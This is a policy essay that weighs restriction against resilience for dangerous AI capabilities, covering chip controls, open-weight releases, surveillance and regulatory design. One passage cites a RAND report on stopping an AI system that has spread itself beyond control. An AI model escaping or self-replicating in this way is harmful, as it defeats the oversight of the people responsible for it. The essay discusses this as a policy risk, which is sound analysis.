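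Supporters' better reply is that chip controls don't have to be perfect. Chip locks only need to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, and each new generation of chips can have stronger locks. Even imperfect controls could keep many small groups from developing dangerous capabilities for a few years. After that, most of the protection would have to come from restricting things that AI progress doesn't make cheaper, such as dangerous biological materials.

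### Using the delay to build defences

Toner would accept that dangerous abilities will spread, and use the adaptation buffer to prepare. This still allows some restriction, such as companies keeping new frontier models private for a while, which Toner thinks is useful because it lengthens the buffer. Toner also sees value in companies running trials to measure how much a model helps people make weapons, because early warning lengthens the buffer too. In the meantime, governments could stockpile protective equipment, fund vaccines and drugs that work against many viruses, and help power and water companies rework their security.

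Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, offer a way to find such measures by dividing the path to harm into five steps. Someone develops a capability, other people get access to it, one of them uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Rules on copying and rebuilding act on the first two steps, while adaptation acts on the other three.

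Their example is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff into giving access to its files. The company can make its staff's contact details harder to find, which may prevent the attempt. It can train staff to recognise such emails and require a second person to approve access to sensitive files, which may make the attempt fail. It can also keep false documents on its servers, so that a buyer can't trust what the criminal steals. These measures work equally well whether the criminal downloaded, stole or rebuilt the model.

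These defences also don't require a government to find every developer. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3, which was a frontier model in 2020. If a dangerous capability spreads in the same way, regulators will have many more developers to watch, but a hospital's defences will still need to stop the same attack.

Toner admits that the buffer could be too short if several threats arrived together, or if somebody found a technique that suddenly made already published models much better at hacking. In the second case, defenders would have no buffer at all, because attackers would already have the weights. Toner still expects preparation to work better than trying to restrict access forever. In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that could help novices make known pathogens, so governments have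 had warning of that threat.

This position favours different rules for copying and rebuilding. A short delay before publishing weights gives defenders time to prepare for misuse. Toner would keep chip controls for frontier targets and thinks features built into chips might help verify an agreement between the United States and China.

### Putting resilience ahead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more suspicious of restrictions than Toner is. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming impossible to control. In a 2026 essay for the institute, they argue that any serious attempt to keep a capability scarce would have to keep expanding. A government that restricted open weights would also have to restrict hosted models that could do the same things.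 It might then want to control what researchers publish or which countries they can work in. Narayanan and Kapoor ask supporters of restriction to say in advance where they would stop.

The essay calls an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts before any harm has happened, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The order against Anthropic came soon after the essay and fits this description well. The Commerce Department acted on a demonstration rather than actual harm, cut off foreign customers who had done nothing wrong, and issued the order by letter.

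Their preferred precedent is the automated tools that search software for flaws. For years, these tools have found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone could download them. Defenders used them too, and had better access to their own systems than attackers did. By contrast, the US government limited exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. It eventually lifted those restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

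Kapoor and Narayanan still hold this position while expecting AI to improve quickly. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) predicts that highly capable models will stay widely available and calls resilience the most neglected part of a broad set of defences. A RAND paper (2026) also recommends making resilience the central goal of AI policy.

But resilience requires many institutions to do their jobs well. Congress has to provide money, agencies have to work together, and thousands of hospitals and small companies have to act on what they learn. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government isn't known for this. The goal is also vague. The more than 50 experts who gave their views for ITPro's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* couldn't agree on a definition. The OpenAI Foundation has nevertheless committed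 $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI".

The journalist Derek Thompson, whose argument Kapoor and Narayanan were answering, says that even developers may not know what dangerous abilities a new model has, and that it is difficult to prepare for a threat nobody has identified. He thinks this can justify stopping companies from selling some products.

Kapoor and Narayanan reply that restriction is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. If someone finds a much cheaper way to train models, a country that relied on scarcity will lose its protection all at once. Screening biological orders or fixing software faster would help wherever an attack came from. That is a convincing reason to invest in resilience whatever else a government does, but a weak reason to reject short restrictions. They also accept that limiting access to advanced models might help for a while.

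The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export-Control the Future* recommends controlling AI where people use it, by securing and monitoring cloud services, APIs and identity systems, instead of relying on chip controls. This could work well for hosted models, but not for downloaded weights.

### Judging each release separately

Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* rejects a blanket ban on exporting open models. Developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, which would defeat the purpose of openness. Foreigners could still get the files through intermediaries, and the ban wouldn't stop anyone from misusing a model domestically.

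The article instead proposes that each developer assess a model's marginal risk and that an independent body check the result. Most models could stay open, but one that could help design a biological weapon might go only to vetted researchers. The assessment would also depend on who might misuse the model. Publishing the model might add a lot to a small group's abilities but little to China's, since China may already have powerful closed models.

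Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes an incentive to publish open-weight models. American developers want protection from competition law so they can work together against theft and distillation. They would get it only if they committed to publishing capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after each model passed an independent risk evaluation. This would limit theft and distillation while encouraging people to copy published weights, which makes sense if the evaluations can reliably identify the dangerous models.

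But a careful decision by one developer doesn't bind others. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the United States to make safer alternatives to the Chinese models a national priority. Better American models might attract users who care about safety, but someone looking for a model without safeguards could still choose the most dangerous one available.

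China has its own reasons to limit releases, and The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) suggests that limits may now be necessary. The day after Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to encourage open source, but also warned about AI's advance. A shared ban on a few kinds of release, such as the one Hendrycks and colleagues propose for models with expert-level virology skills, would be much easier to agree on than a common policy for every model. But judging releases one by one covers only publication, so it would not stop a company from rebuilding a dangerous model and keeping it private.

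### Where the positions part

One disagreement is about how long restrictions can delay the spread of dangerous capabilities. Kapoor and Narayanan expect a few months, while Hendrycks and colleagues hope to keep weapons-capable models from terrorists for much longer. For hacking, the measured lag of four to seven months supports the shorter estimate. But that lag was measured under weak rules, when Chinese companies published many of their best models and trained on American models' answers. A rule that stopped publication in every leading country might delay the spread for longer, though no one has tried it.

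The positions also differ on whether defenders can use the time. So many critical flaws became known in October 2026, including in the web programming language PHP and the code-hosting service GitLab, that people started calling the month "Black October". Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that reports of overstretched security teams seemed like "the system working", because more people were repairing the internet. Lambert also expects the rise in newly found flaws to take a long time to level off.

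A month like that is consistent with either view. It would be more useful to know how long hospitals and small agencies take to install a fix, and how long attackers take to use the flaw. There is even less evidence about pathogens.

The answer also depends on whom people fear. Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* reports that leading developers and government testing institutes now treat a major terrorist attack using AI as a credible concern. Few terrorist groups could train a frontier model, so people who mainly fear such an attack should care most about published weights, safeguards on hosted models and access to dangerous materials. Chips should matter more to those who mainly fear a rival state, since a state may be able to steal the weights or rebuild the model anyway.

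A company could lose control of a model it built itself, so rules against copying would reduce this risk only by reducing the number of companies that could make the mistake. Barnett cites a RAND report on how to stop an AI system that had spread by itself. The options included shutting down the global internet and using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics, and Barnett thinks even those might fail. Limits on training come early enough to prevent this loss of control. Toner is much less confident that adaptation would help. The probability of such a loss of control is very uncertain, so evidence about theft or open-weight models can't settle this part of the disagreement.

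Governments can make some preparations before settling this question. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues focus on automated AI research and are unsure whether slowing it would be worthwhile. They recommend developing ways to verify what other countries are doing and deciding in advance which results should trigger action. If a model crossed one of those thresholds, the government would encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work. They also want measures that have few downsides if the danger never arrives and don't create powers that someone is likely to misuse.

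### How much surveillance would lasting controls need?

Toner objects to lasting controls partly because they would need more and more surveillance as costs fell. Bernardi and colleagues warn that rules tied to a fixed ability could someday cover individual citizens, which they consider impractical and undesirable. Toner adds that some people in AI safety have argued for totalitarian surveillance as a long-term solution, and asks those who want something milder to say so.

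Barnett's best answer is that preventing a dangerous model from being built takes less surveillance than containing one that already exists. That seems right, but only while training remains expensive. To keep it expensive, Barnett would restrict research and have officials interview researchers, so much of the surveillance would shift from machines to people.

Some monitoring could become less intrusive. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could inspect a data centre's code and commands and report only whether the owner was following the rules. A rival's inspectors would then learn no trade or military secrets, provided both sides trusted the system. This would help with a few hundred large sites, but it wouldn't do much for people who object to having their own computers inspected.

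Guarding weights requires less surveillance of the public than preventing independent development, at least before a leak. Most of the burden falls on developers and their staff, who face background checks and limits on what they can access. After a leak, stopping people from running the copy could mean searching private computers worldwide. A government could therefore require strong security beforehand and rule out mass searches afterwards.

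It could limit the surveillance of training in a similar way, by permanently exempting clusters of fewer than a few hundred chips. As costs fell, someone would eventually be able to train a dangerous model on an exempt cluster. The exemption would therefore be unacceptable to anyone who wants permanent prevention, but it fits Toner's aim of a limited delay.

### One regime or two

Separate regimes would have one law for holders of dangerous weights and another for large training projects. A combined regime would make one regulator responsible for controlling a dangerous capability, however someone obtained it.

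| | Separate regimes | Combined regime |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Holders of weights under one law; chip sellers, data centres and developers under the other | All of them, under one regulator |
| What triggers the rule | Tests of the model for weights; planned computing for training | Must use both triggers to cover small models and act before training |
| What officials must prove | That a company holds a dangerous model, or is running a forbidden training project | That someone has or is building the capability |
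| If one part fails | The other law stays in force, but people can switch routes | The regulator can respond across routes, but a repeal can remove everything |

The same few companies train the largest models and hold the most dangerous weights, so separate regimes for copying and rebuilding would make them report much of the same information twice. But a combined regime would still need separate duties for other businesses, such as a cloud company that holds another developer's weights without training anything, or a chip dealer that has no model.

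The triggers have to differ because nobody can test a model before it exists. A rule on training has to rely on something officials can know in advance, such as the size of the planned run. A rule on weights can rely on test results, so it would also cover a small distilled model that took little computing to train. A sensible way to connect the two is to have a large planned run trigger testing during training. If a partly trained model showed a dangerous ability, the developer would have to pause or improve its security before continuing.

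The strongest reason to combine some of the rules is that investigators often can't tell whether a developer distilled a model or built it independently. A law with different security duties for each would be hard to enforce. It would also make little sense, because a thief can do the same harm with either model. Anyone who holds dangerous weights should have the same duty to protect them. Prosecutors would still need to show where the weights came from to punish theft, and the government would need evidence of distillation before it imposed sanctions for it.

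Separate laws look better when one part is much easier to defend in court or in politics. Suppose that over ten years a rule on weight security has a 10% chance of being repealed or struck down, and a ban on large training runs has a 40% chance. In its own law, the security rule has a 90% chance of surviving. If one law contains both and falls whenever either part does, that chance drops to 54%, assuming the risks are independent. Judges can sometimes remove one part of a law and leave the rest, but a new government that dislikes the ban may repeal the whole law.

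The AI Diffusion Rule combined a control on closed weights with new worldwide limits on chips, and the Trump administration abandoned both together. The older limits on selling chips to China were in separate rules and stayed in force.

Separate laws could also leave a gap between the agencies enforcing them. A company might download an open-weight base model, buy a closed model's answers from a reseller and rent chips abroad. The weights agency would see no theft, and the training agency might see only a modest training run. Barnett also points out that one failure can make others worse. If officials lose track of many chips, every improvement in algorithms becomes more dangerous because more hidden hardware can use it. Separate laws would therefore work better if the agencies shared evidence and used the same tests to decide which models are dangerous.

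Each law would still be somewhat useful if the other failed. If someone stole and published a dangerous model, chip controls could restrict how many copies each person ran. If a new developer evaded the training limit, a security law could at least require it to protect the resulting model, if it was in a country that enforced the law.
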